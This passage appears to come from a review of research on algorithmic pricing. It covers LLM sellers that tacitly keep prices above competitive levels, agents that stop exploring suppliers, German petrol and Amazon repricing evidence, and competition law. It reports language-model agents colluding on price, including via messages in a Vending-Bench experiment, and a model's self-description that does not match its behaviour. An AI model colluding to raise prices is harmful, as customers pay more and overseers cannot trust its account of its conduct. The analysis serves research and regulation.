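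The result for unequal patience is also hard to explain by threats. Later punishment cannot deter a shortsighted seller, so if threats were keeping prices up, prices should fall to the Nash level. With the DeepSeek model they stayed 10% above it. In one run, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the shortsighted one 1.60, close to the 1.64 and 1.55 that Brown and MacKay's theory gives for a slow firm and a fast one. In that theory, the slow firm keeps its price up because it expects its rival to follow. Something similar may have happened here, without any threat.

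When only one seller could see past prices, the other settled at 1.60 in the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, and the better-informed seller undercut it at 1.55. They say this supports restricting the data that competitors share, but they did not test what happens when neither seller can see the other's prices. In Arslan and colleagues' experiments with prompted models, Qwen models with one steady rival earned broadly similar profits whether or not they could see its price.

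When the 32-billion-parameter model faced a 14-billion-parameter version, the average price was 1.78, almost as high as with two large models, but prices took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. Based on what the models wrote, Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as the leader and the smaller one as the follower. In the run they describe, though, the larger model ended up slightly undercutting the smaller one.

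### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers in the market. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. All three percentages use the two-seller Nash price, 1.47, as the competitive level, although the Nash price falls as sellers join. The next table compares each market with its own benchmarks, calculated from the demand formula.

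| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Above own Nash price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 0.73 |
| Three | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| Four | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.42 |
| Five | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.26 |

Three sellers charged almost exactly the monopoly price for their market. Five sellers charged at least 15% more than the Nash price for theirs, although they seem nearly competitive in the original comparison. The true figure is probably higher because their reported price averages the lowest price in each run's last round.

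Prices were lower with four or five sellers than with three, so more competition seems to have helped customers. But adding a third seller did not help, and prices stayed above the competitive level even with five. Prices took 542 rounds to settle with four sellers, and with five they did not meet the researchers' test of convergence within 1,000 rounds.

### Markets with several model families

In the experiments so far, the sellers mostly ran the same model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee put four sellers in a market and varied which model ran each one. The models were cheap versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee tested every combination in 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The table gives the average profit index when two sellers used the model in the row and two used the model in the column. On the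 diagonal, all four sellers used the same model.

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| **Claude** | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| **GPT** | 0.35 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.15 |

Results differed greatly between models. Claude and Gemini sellers captured most of the extra profit available, while DeepSeek sellers often undercut each other by a cent at a time until they were near the Nash price. GPT sellers charged an average of 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have by competing.

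Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with one model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with one seller from each family had an index of only 0.02, and their average price of 1.41 was close to the Nash price of 1.33. But the pairing of Gemini and Claude was more profitable than either model alone. Lee's main statistical test does not confirm any of these effects after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the overall pattern is more informative than any one combination.

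Opening prices explain part of the pattern. Gemini started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50 in every run. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models mostly stopped changing them. The market stayed at the level it had reached by then, and that level was usually higher if the market included Gemini. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at the opening price of 3.00. The sellers earned less than half the Nash profit at that price, yet their notes described a stable, cooperative equilibrium.

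A frozen price of this kind does not need a threat to support it. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini cut its price in the next round in only 22% of cases and Claude in only 18%. A seller at the monopoly price could have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting to 1.50 while the others kept their prices unchanged. Rivals might have responded more strongly to such a large cut, or after a delay, but Lee did not force price cuts to test this. Still, the simplest explanation is that these models stopped looking for better prices.

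### Keeping the price up costs the leader money

In markets with two model families, DeepSeek sellers earned more than those from any other family, Claude sellers earned more than Gemini or GPT sellers, and Gemini sellers earned more than GPT sellers. When Gemini sellers competed with DeepSeek sellers, for example, they charged 1.85 on average and had a profit index of 0.59, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87. Lee connects this to an older theory of price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price up and its followers gain customers by charging slightly less. In the market with all four families, however, Claude earned the most, and DeepSeek came second.

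Fish and colleagues found the same thing when they gave one GPT-4 seller the profit prompt and the other the sales prompt. Both charged more than the Nash price. The seller with the profit prompt charged more than its rival and earned less, though it charged less than it did against a copy of itself.

Whether a firm would gain by switching from software that leads to software that follows depends on what the other firms do. The Gemini sellers earned less than their DeepSeek rivals, but their index of 0.59 was still well above the 0.24 that sellers earned when all four used DeepSeek. If both leaders became followers, all four sellers would probably earn less. A single firm might still gain by switching, but Lee did not test markets with three sellers using one model and one using another.

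These results also make it harder for a regulator to tell which firm is responsible for a high price, because the firm that raised the price would be the one that gained least, and the firm that gained most might never have raised its price.

### Dividing markets instead of raising prices

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) studied two firms that chose how much of two goods to produce. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than the other firm could. According to Lee's summary, agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 each withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply, although they could not communicate.

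Some specialisation of this sort is normal. Suppose two firms can each make two goods, and each firm has the lower cost for one of them. Each good sells for 100 minus the total quantity produced, and a unit costs 20 for one firm and 40 for the other. In competition, the firms produce about 33 and 13 units of a good, and its price is about 53. If the higher-cost firm withdraws, the other produces 40 units and the price rises to 60. If each firm withdraws from the good it makes at higher cost, each earns 1,600 per round instead of about 1,290. Either could earn another 100 by returning to the other's market with 10 units, so neither is maximising its current profit. If the higher cost were 60 or more, withdrawing would be ordinary competition. Evidence of market division therefore depends on whether a firm leaves a market where it could have made money.

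Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) built on this market using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Lee, pairs of models from different companies colluded roughly as much as pairs of the same model, so using different software did not reliably protect customers here either. An external enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, but instructions prohibiting it did not.

Keppo and colleagues obtained a very different result when they told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion without specifying how. Two patient sellers cut their average price from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above their cost of 1. At that price, each would earn about a tenth of the Nash profit. The instruction lowered prices but did not produce normal competition, and few firms would want to use it. The two experiments differ in the market and the wording of the instruction, so they do not establish whether such instructions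 work in general.

### Prompts tuned for profit

Firms may soon let software write the instructions as well. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two GPT-5.2 sellers a shared set of extra instructions, initially empty. After the sellers played four simulated markets for 30 rounds each, another language model read the records and revised the instructions to increase profit. Tian repeated this three times, then tested the final instructions in four new markets.

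The revised instructions advised sellers to think about their price relative to the rival's, keep a steady discount, avoid identical prices and stop experimenting after a few poor results. Prices became steadier, and the two sellers divided profits more evenly. Each seller's profit moved closer to its own monopoly level (p = 0.03), but total profit did not change significantly and there were few markets, so this is modest evidence of better coordination. The advice to keep a discount also seems an odd way to get sellers to collude, since they cannot both price below each other at once.

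The larger concern is that the optimising model read both sellers' records and gave both the same instructions, written to raise their combined profit. Tian prohibited it from using the instructions to pass secrets or specific prices, and the sellers exchanged no messages. But two independent firms would not normally share an adviser working for their joint profit. The experiment is closer to a software supplier tuning one product for several competitors than to sellers separately learning to collude. Cao and Hu's theory of a shared model describes a similar risk.

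### When sellers can write to each other

Apart from Tian's shared instructions, the sellers in these experiments could influence each other only through their actions in the market. Fish and colleagues made sure that the companies providing the models did not train on the experiment's queries, so training could not become an indirect channel between sellers. Sellers that can exchange messages can agree on a price directly, which is explicit collusion and requires a separate kind of evidence.

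Fish and colleagues summarise *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) as an experiment in which language models had other means of communication and used them to collude. This suggests that experiments without messages may understate the risk in markets where agents can talk. It does not show that models keep prices high when they cannot talk, or that their agreements will last, since each seller can still gain by breaking them.

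Asking a model about its intentions is a poor way to detect either kind of collusion. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers. It answered that it would not, but its explanation concerned setting prices together with competitors. Two shops could receive that answer, let the same model set their prices, and still end up with prices above the competitive level.

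### Few runs and short-lived models

Small samples make some of these findings unstable. Lee collected the 20 runs for each market on two consecutive days. Relative to markets with only one of the two models, combining Gemini and GPT lowered the profit index by 0.30 on the first day and raised it by 0.43 on the second. Similar swings could have gone undetected in Keppo and colleagues' main experiment, which had ten runs per condition, although prices varied little between runs. A full run took two to three days of computing, which makes larger samples difficult to collect.

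Their runs also ended once prices had stayed close together for 100 rounds. Lee did not stop runs early because a pilot showed that some markets changed course later, more often with some models than with others. A price that looks settled after 200 rounds may therefore not last.

The markets are simple, with constant costs, one product per seller, and no sellers entering or leaving. Fish and colleagues added small random changes in demand and, in a separate test, made one seller's product better than the other's. Prices stayed above the competitive level in both cases. A real shop would also have to deal with stock, advertising and customers who remember past prices.

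Studies are hard to compare because they use different prompts as well as different models. Lee used a shortened version of the profit prompt, which had produced higher prices than the sales prompt with GPT-4. A version of the sales prompt might have made the same four models look more competitive. Lee also expects the ranking of models to change as companies replace them every few months. But Fish and colleagues, who observed supracompetitive prices with GPT-4 at the end of 2023, still observed them with GPT-5.2 two years later, although the newer model's profits were further from the monopoly level.

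## Experiments with language models choosing whom to deal with

In Lee's four-seller markets, some language models stopped looking for better prices after about 30 rounds. A purchasing agent with the same habit would settle on a supplier after a few orders and never learn that another had become better. Most evidence on whether this happens comes from simple choice problems, because researchers built the simulated markets mainly to study other things.

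### Exploring among unknown options

The standard test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round the player picks one of several options, and each option gives a reward with a fixed probability that the player has to learn. The box buyer faces a similar problem with its suppliers.

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) gave language models this game, with the record of past rounds in the prompt. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 never picked the best option in the second half of the run. *DORA Explorer* (2026) also measures these "suffix failures".

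Better prompts help to some extent. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) finds that models often commit early to a worse option unless prompted to explore. Even then, GPT-4 struggled when the options' success rates differed by only 0.2. According to *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), models do better with a short statistical summary of past results. They can also pick a few promising candidates from a large set for a conventional algorithm to test. A purchasing agent could work this way, with the model shortlisting suppliers and the algorithm deciding how often to try each.

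The more recent *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) still finds that models explore too little when choosing between two options. In one game, both options paid out 25% of the time. In the other, one paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. In both games, the models rarely went back to check an option they had rejected. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, did not change the underlying strategy.

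Real suppliers also have names and descriptions. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that models explore less when the options have meaningful labels. This improves results if the label fits the payoffs and severely harms them if it doesn't. A supplier could therefore gain from a reassuring name before it has delivered anything.

A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to how much it explores. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) finds that reasoning models mention exploration in 92% of their reasoning records on biochemical tasks. But a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with more novel or rarer choices unless the model had a tool that estimated its uncertainty.

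### Sticking with the worse of two peers

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of partner lock-in. In each of 30 runs, a language model had 50 rounds in which to delegate work to one of two peers, one of which was better. The models usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs they chose the worse peer and never switched.

The study compares them with UCB (upper confidence bound), a conventional algorithm that favours options it has rarely tried. A common version picks the option with the highest value of

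$$\text{average payoff so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $n$ the number of times the algorithm has tried that option. Suppose it has used one peer 40 times with an average payoff of 0.7, and the other four times with an average of 0.5. The scores are about 1.13 and 1.88, so it tries the neglected peer again. In the experiment, UCB explored both peers and then mostly used the better one.

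Early commitment leads to many mistakes because a few trials often fail to show which peer is better. Suppose one peer succeeds 70% of the time and the other 50%. An agent that tries each once, keeps whichever did better and tosses a coin after a tie will choose the worse peer 40% of the time. If it tries each ten times first, it will choose the worse peer about 18% of the time.

The runs in which a model stayed with the worse peer fit the definition of partner lock-in. But the better peer seems to have been better from the start, so these models failed to find a good partner in the first place. The experiment does not test for a different mistake, in which an agent chooses well at first and then misses a later improvement in another partner. Unlike suppliers, the peers also did not charge prices or compete for work.

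### Agents that hire each other

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, built a market called Diagon in which 25 agents hire each other. The agents run on five families of language models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. In each of 24 rounds, every agent receives two tasks that it must offer to others. The others submit sealed bids, and the hiring agent chooses a bid based on price, reputation and proposed approach. After seeing the work, it decides whether to pay the full price or as little as half. The payment is added to both agents' public records. Agents can also keep private notes between rounds, which could help them remember good partners.

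Liu and colleagues report that agents formed reciprocal links, in which each had hired the other, far more often than the chance level of about 8%, and they interpret these links as trust relationships. However, the chance level rises with the number of hires counted. There are 600 possible combinations of hirer and contractor, and the three baseline runs averaged about 650 transactions each. If agents had hired at random, about two thirds of the combinations would have occurred by the end of a run, so about two thirds of the links would have been reciprocal. A chance level of 8% corresponds to only about 50 hires, or two rounds of trade. The comparison is therefore informative only if the observed links come from a similarly short period.

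Reciprocal links also don't measure loyalty. An agent that always hired the same contractor but never worked for it would have no reciprocal links. Two popular contractors might also hire each other simply because everyone hires them, and a few agents did win a disproportionate share of the contracts.

The number of distinct trading pairs grew over time, but this doesn't show that agents kept trying new partners, because a running total would grow even if most agents had settled down. One version of the paper describes the market as becoming more concentrated, while the July 2026 version describes it as becoming less concentrated. Neither trend would show whether agents were loyal to their contractors, because loyalty can be high even when market concentration is low. A better measure would be how often each agent rehired the same contractor when others bid for the task, which researchers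 could calculate from the logs that Liu and colleagues have released.

In a separate run, agents could see which model family the others belonged to, and the share of trades between different families fell from 86% to 67%. Random hiring would give about 83%, since 20 of an agent's 24 possible partners belong to other families. So the agents showed almost no preference for their own family until they could identify it, and then traded within it about twice as often as chance would predict. An agent could satisfy this preference for a type of partner while changing partners every round.

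### A shared favourite on the first day

Many buyers can choose the same seller even when none of them is loyal to it. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 50 shippers, each with one load of freight to send every day for 30 days. A language model chose among 20 trucking companies, or carriers, for each shipper. It saw every listed carrier's price, customer rating, size and specialty, along with a summary of the shipper's last five shipments. It then ranked three carriers, and the load went to the highest-ranked one with enough capacity left. Carriers that turned loads away raised their prices the next day.

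On the first day of one simulated market, when the shippers had no history with any carrier, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the same carrier most often. It received between 19 and 38 of the 50 first choices and was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers. With a newly generated set of carriers, the models favoured a different one.

This is shared preference rather than lock-in, because the models received the same information, weighed it in similar ways and reached the same answer without any past dealings. They also left the favourite when its terms got worse. In the run that Ezaki and colleagues describe in most detail, the favourite's price reached the maximum allowed by day 13, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Shippers turned to cheap carriers with few or no ratings, one of which carried 81 loads during the month.

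Shippers could easily leave a carrier in this market, whereas locked-in buyers would have been slower to leave. Each shipper saw current prices every day, so it could learn about a better price without placing an order. When a carrier was full, its customers also turned to their second and third choices. When the researchers made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite carrier lost customers more slowly but ended up with a similar share. They concluded that the capacity limits spread demand across carriers and that rising prices determined how quickly it spread.

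The table shows how concentrated demand was at the end of the month. All shippers used the GPT model unless noted otherwise. Each figure is the top three carriers' share of first choices, weighted toward recent days.

| What the shippers saw | Top three carriers' share |
|---|---|
| 3 to 10 carriers | 26–31% |
| 15 carriers | 40% |
| 20 carriers | 43% in five runs, 46% in ten |
| 20 carriers, with true reliability instead of customer ratings | 46% |
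| 20 carriers, with shippers divided among three companies' models | 41% |
| 20 carriers, with each one's remaining capacity that day | 29% |
| 20 carriers, but shippers chose at random | 18% |

Longer lists led to more concentration mainly because different shippers' lists overlapped more. A shipper that sees three of the 20 carriers has a 15% chance of seeing the favourite, while one that sees all 20 is certain to see it. When the favourite was on the list, shippers chose it less often from long lists than from short ones. But overlap does not explain everything, because concentration among Claude shippers stayed between 25% and 31% at every list length.

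Showing shippers each carrier's remaining capacity raised their average gain per load from 0.19 to 0.41 in the study's units, mostly because they could avoid full carriers and so had fewer failed shipments. Mixing models from different companies had no clear effect, probably because the models favoured the same carrier. But all the shippers used the same prompt, apart from their stated priority, so purchasing agents designed by different firms might choose the same carrier less often.

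Ezaki and colleagues call some of their markets "locked in" because one carrier kept a large share of demand. They did not measure whether individual shippers kept returning to the same carrier. Even if shippers did return, each might have compared all the carriers every day and found the same one best. A researcher could test this by showing the final day's list to a new agent with no shipping history. If the new agent chose the same carrier as the original shipper, the history would not be needed to explain the apparent loyalty.

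### Accepting the first offer

A buyer can also choose a supplier because it answered first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) sets up a market in which language models order meals or hire contractors for customers, while other models represent the businesses. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions and waits for proposals.

Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 when it was hiring contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. In a related test of list position, the businesses were identical. If they were also identical in this test, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first proposal.

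Other results suggest that limited comparison harms customers. Most models contacted only a few businesses, even when the search returned many more. When the number of search results in the restaurant market rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all the businesses it found and did no better, so a model also has to judge the offers well.

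Bansal and colleagues did not let agents learn from earlier purchases, so they could not observe loyalty. But a habit of accepting the first proposal could easily turn into lock-in if purchases repeated. Suppose an agent always contacts its previous supplier first, receives that supplier's proposal first, and accepts it 90% of the time. A supplier that won the first order by replying slightly sooner would then receive ten orders in a row on average, even if every other proposal were better.

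### Partners that stay together by design

In some experiments the rules keep partners together, so stable pairs are not evidence of loyalty. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (Fan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marriage market with 50 men and 50 women. A language model scores how much each person would like a potential partner, but fixed rules decide who proposes, who accepts and who leaves. Someone in a temporary relationship always leaves if a potential partner with a sufficiently higher score accepts them.

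At the end of each period, every temporary pair has a 5% chance of becoming permanent. At that rate, half the pairs that nobody breaks up would be permanent within 14 periods. The paper's main method left an average of 16 cases at the end where a man and a woman would both have preferred each other to their actual partners. This apparent lock-in occurs because people meet only a few candidates at a time and cannot leave a permanent match, not because the language model decides to stop looking.

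In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the same group of language models negotiates several times in succession and votes on each proposal, so trust from one negotiation can influence the next. Because the models cannot choose their partners, the experiment can show how keeping the same partners affects negotiations, but not whether the models would choose to stay with them.

An early deal might also shape later ones. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agreements between language models depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what the two sides valued. If a buyer and a supplier opened each negotiation with the terms of their last deal, a poor first deal could persist even though both were free to change it.

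In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate considerably more with fixed partners than with shuffled ones, but most of the small open models tested in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) do not.

### Offering a settled buyer something better

None of these experiments tests for lock-in in the stricter sense, where an agent that has settled on one partner fails to discover that another it has neglected has improved. The freight study comes closest because its prices changed every day, but its shippers could see the new prices without trying another partner.

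A suitable experiment could have the box buyer, a language model, place 100 orders with any of four suppliers and learn what a supplier's boxes are worth only when they arrive. One supplier's boxes are worth about 10 per order and the others' about 7. Once the buyer has placed 19 of its last 20 orders with the best supplier, the researcher saves its history, as Cahyono did with the co-workers, and resumes several copies of the buyer from that point. One copy continues unchanged to show how often the buyer would try another supplier anyway. In the rest, a neglected supplier's boxes become worth 13.

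| What the buyer knows | What it would suggest if the buyer did not switch |
|---|---|
| It keeps its history and receives no notice of the change | It has stopped looking, or explores too little |
| It keeps its history and learns of the better offer | It distrusts the offer or sticks to its habit |
| It starts again with no history and receives no notice | It explores too little even without an established favourite |

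If buyers without a history usually find the improved supplier but settled buyers do not, the history is holding the settled buyers back. The researcher should also swap the suppliers' names between runs, since a model might prefer a name regardless of the boxes. Copies of one history resemble each other, so the experiment would need dozens of buyers that had settled separately.

Stopping the search is sometimes the right choice. Suppose the buyer believes there is a 10% chance that a neglected supplier has improved from 7 to 13. One trial order carries an expected loss of 2.7, because the buyer will probably receive worse boxes. If 50 orders remain, the expected gain is about 15, so the trial is worthwhile. If only five remain, the expected gain is 1.5, and the buyer should stay with its current supplier. The prompt should therefore state how many orders remain and that suppliers may change,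 and the researcher should give the same history to a conventional algorithm designed for changing payoffs. If the buyer has settled on one supplier and keeps missing offers that the algorithm finds, it would be exploring too little.

The researcher could also gradually reduce the value of the favourite supplier's boxes while keeping the other suppliers' boxes the same. The point at which the buyer left would show how much value a supplier could take from a loyal language model before losing its business.

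## What deployed systems and legal cases show

The pricing and purchasing programs described so far operated in markets that researchers built. Firms also use pricing software to sell petrol, shoes and headphones. A few researchers have studied the resulting prices, usually without seeing the programs.

### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where self-learning pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, the stations have had to report every price change to a government database in real time. Apps and websites publish the prices, so a station can see a rival's price cut almost at once.

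No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each one, they found the week with the sharpest change. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they classified the station as an adopter. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in a summary of the study that about 20% of stations met this test.

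This method can wrongly count a station as a software user, because every station has a week of sharpest change, even if it never bought any software, and two such weeks can fall close together by chance. But chance would not explain why most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, just as suppliers began to promote the software.

Adopters may also have differed from other stations in ways that affected their profits. A capable manager, for example, might buy the software but would have set better prices even without it. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but should not otherwise affect a station's profits. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology or train staff to use it. If 60% of one brand's stations adopt and only 5% of another's do, a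 station's brand helps predict whether it adopts, however good its manager is. The method would give the wrong answer if brands that supported the software also changed their pricing policy in some other way at the same time.

Adopting the software raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail and wholesale prices, by about 15% on average. Only stations with competitors nearby gained. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without nearby competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted the software.

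The table compares these results with those of a 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues, which identified adopters differently.

| | Published version | 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Test for adoption | Two of four changes | Two of three changes |
| Stations classified as adopters | About 20% | About 30% |
| Average effect on margins | About +15% | About +9% |
| Stations without competitors | No increase | No significant change |
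| Small markets where only some stations adopted | No increase | No change |
| Small markets where all stations adopted | Almost +40% | About +38% |

The small markets had exactly two stations in the draft and two or three in the published version. The largest effect is similar in both versions, although MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a talk by Ershov, gives it as 30%. In the draft, prices in the two-station markets rose by 4 cents a litre, or about €2 on a 50-litre tank.

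### Did the stations' programs learn to collude?

In the 2021 draft, margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing software. Assad and colleagues consider this consistent with programs gradually learning to collude. Q-learners like those of Calvano and colleagues would need far longer than a year to learn this, but the software's developers say their programs train on past data before setting any prices. The delay could also have arisen because managers took a year to trust the software and stop overriding it. The draft's data end in December 2018, so they cover only about six months of higher margins for stations that adopted in mid-2017.

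The stations' reactions to each other provide more direct evidence. Where all stations had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A program that simply copied its rival would follow both cuts and rises. However, the frequency of immediate responses does not show whether those responses went beyond an ordinary competitor's or made the original cut unprofitable.

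Brown and MacKay's theory of fast and slow sellers does not easily explain the results. It predicts higher prices when only one seller reacts quickly, but margins did not change in markets where only one station had adopted a pricing program. Two programs that react to each other could still keep prices high by following rules their owners chose, without having learned to do so.

Nobody outside the firms knows which program each station used, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Harrington (2024) writes that stations in Germany widely adopted software from a2i Systems, but the price data do not identify the supplier. If two neighbouring stations used the same supplier, the higher margins could reflect a shared model or shared data rather than two programs that learned separately. Clark and Ershov therefore want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software.

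The German data also cannot show whether facing the same rival repeatedly raises prices, because petrol stations do not move and so had the same neighbours before and after adoption.

### Online sellers that reset their prices

Automated pricing can also lower prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) uses data from a company that reprices products for independent sellers on Amazon. Sellers of the same product share one page, and most purchases go to the offer that Amazon features there, which is usually the cheapest. Sellers who adopted repricing software cut their prices by 17% on average, and market prices fell by nearly 10%.

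Most of this software follows simple rules. A seller chooses a minimum price, and the program slightly undercuts the cheapest rival until it reaches that minimum. Two such programs soon drive the price down, so some sellers use a resetting rule, which undercuts in the same way but jumps back to a high price once it reaches the minimum.

Suppose one seller's program only undercuts, while its rival's program undercuts until the price reaches $16 and then resets to $20. After the reset, the first program undercuts the new price by raising its own to $19.99, and the two work their way down to $16 again. Sellers with daily cycles mostly reset their prices around 4 a.m., when high prices lose them few sales.

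Musolff found that when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4%. A $20 product whose price fell by the earlier 9.67% and then rose by 11.4% would cost $20.13, so resetting could cancel out the whole benefit of the first price war. This comparison is rough because the two estimates may come from different markets.

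The repricing company's system was sometimes too busy to carry out every scheduled reset, usually because of activity on unrelated products. This fault created something close to an experiment. The featured price was about 2% higher on days when a reset went ahead than on days when it did not. The comparison resembles a forced-deviation test, which researchers can rarely run in a real market, but with a price rise instead of a cut.

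The sellers in this market did not need to punish anyone to raise prices, because a program set to stay just below the cheapest competitor also follows that competitor's price up. In Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. The high price depends on the two sellers using different rules, because two sellers that both reset would compete the price down to cost. Cycles were still fairly rare in the data, but Musolff expects them to become more common, and prices to rise considerably, if the available software stays the same.

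### When Amazon follows a price rise

Eunsun Kim, a doctoral candidate at UCLA, recorded the prices of 216 products at large retailers about every two hours from November 2024 to June 2025. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Amazon Can Shape Prices by Responding to Rivals*, Amazon raised a price in roughly 10% of cases when no rival had just done so, but in more than 30% of cases shortly after a rival's increase. After accounting for differences between products, retailers and weeks, Kim estimates that a rival's increase made Amazon 13 to 16 percentage points more likely to raise its own price.

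Amazon matched the rival's new price in about 40% of these responses. Two weeks later, two thirds of the increases that Amazon had matched were still in place, compared with about half of the others. Several shops could have raised prices at about the same time because a supplier did, so the sequence alone does not prove that Amazon was responding to its rivals. Kim does not claim to prove or disprove collusion.

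Kim's explanation is that Amazon attracts most customers when prices are equal. Suppose a rival raises the price of some headphones from $98 to $109. Amazon could stay at $98 and win the rival's few remaining customers, or charge $109 and earn $11 more from each existing customer. The second option can be better for Amazon even if it expects no retaliation. When Kim simulated two Q-learners, one with Amazon's advantages, the seller without them learned to raise prices first, and the dominant seller took most of the extra profit.

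By contrast, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges in its case against Amazon that an internal program called Project Nessie raised Amazon's prices first when it expected other shops to follow. Both accounts could be true, for different products or periods, and Kim's sample is too small to settle the question.

Zhao and Berman reach a more favourable conclusion in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025). Sellers on Amazon also bid against each other for advertising. If their programs learn to bid less, advertising costs fall and prices can fall too. In Amazon data, greater use of algorithms was associated with lower prices for products that took customers a lot of effort to search for. Coordination between sellers may therefore help customers when it reduces a cost that sellers would otherwise pass on.

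### Screening prices for signs of collusion

A competition authority cannot study every market this closely, so it may use statistical screens to decide where to look first. One common screen looks for unusually stable prices. Members of a cartel may avoid changing their prices even when costs change, because the others could mistake a change for cheating.

Suppose that over a year, petrol prices in most towns average €1.60 with a standard deviation of 8 cents, or 5% of the average. In one town the average is €1.70 and the standard deviation is only 2 cents, about 1%. An investigator would look at that town first. But a long-term supply contract could also keep its prices steady, so the screen does not prove collusion.

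Another screen looks for structural breaks, which are dates when prices, or their relationship to costs, suddenly change. Assad and colleagues used this method to infer when stations adopted software. An authority could do the same and check whether margins rose afterwards, if it has records from before the firms adopted the software.

A screen that treats stable prices as a sign of collusion can easily miss pricing programs. In Musolff's data, the price of a product with a daily cycle typically swung by about a quarter of its average, so high prices and high variance went together. Roughly a third of the sessions simulated by Calvano and colleagues also ended in price cycles. Screening for structural breaks is probably more useful, since software can change how often and how fast a firm reacts even if its prices never become stable.

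The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced in *AI and collusion* (March 2026) that it was using machine learning, AI agents and more traditional tools to screen for algorithmic collusion. The CMA treats the screening results as one part of an investigation. To find out why a price is high, an authority would still need to audit the program or its regret.

Screens become much less useful when agents bargain in private. PYMNTS carries the abstract of an article about a hypothetical case in which agents haggle over the last seat on a flight. They might reach a cartel-like price through messages that nobody records and that people may be unable to read. An authority would have no posted prices to compare and would not know which offers the agents had refused. Private deals can be studied if somebody records them, as the Marseille fish records show. Even with records, prices may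 vary for reasons unrelated to collusion, such as one side having a better negotiator.

### When the law requires an agreement

Even if an investigator proved that two programs punish each other's price cuts, their owners might not have broken the law. Competition law mostly prohibits agreements and other contact between firms, not high prices as such. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm adopting pricing software on its own would not violate most jurisdictions' competition statutes, even if the software learns to collude tacitly.

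Firms that agree on prices are still liable if software sets those prices. In a 2016 case, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Where programs only react to each other, the UK's main prohibition applies if the conduct amounts to an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination. The CMA can also investigate a whole market and may order remedies without proving that the firms reached any understanding.

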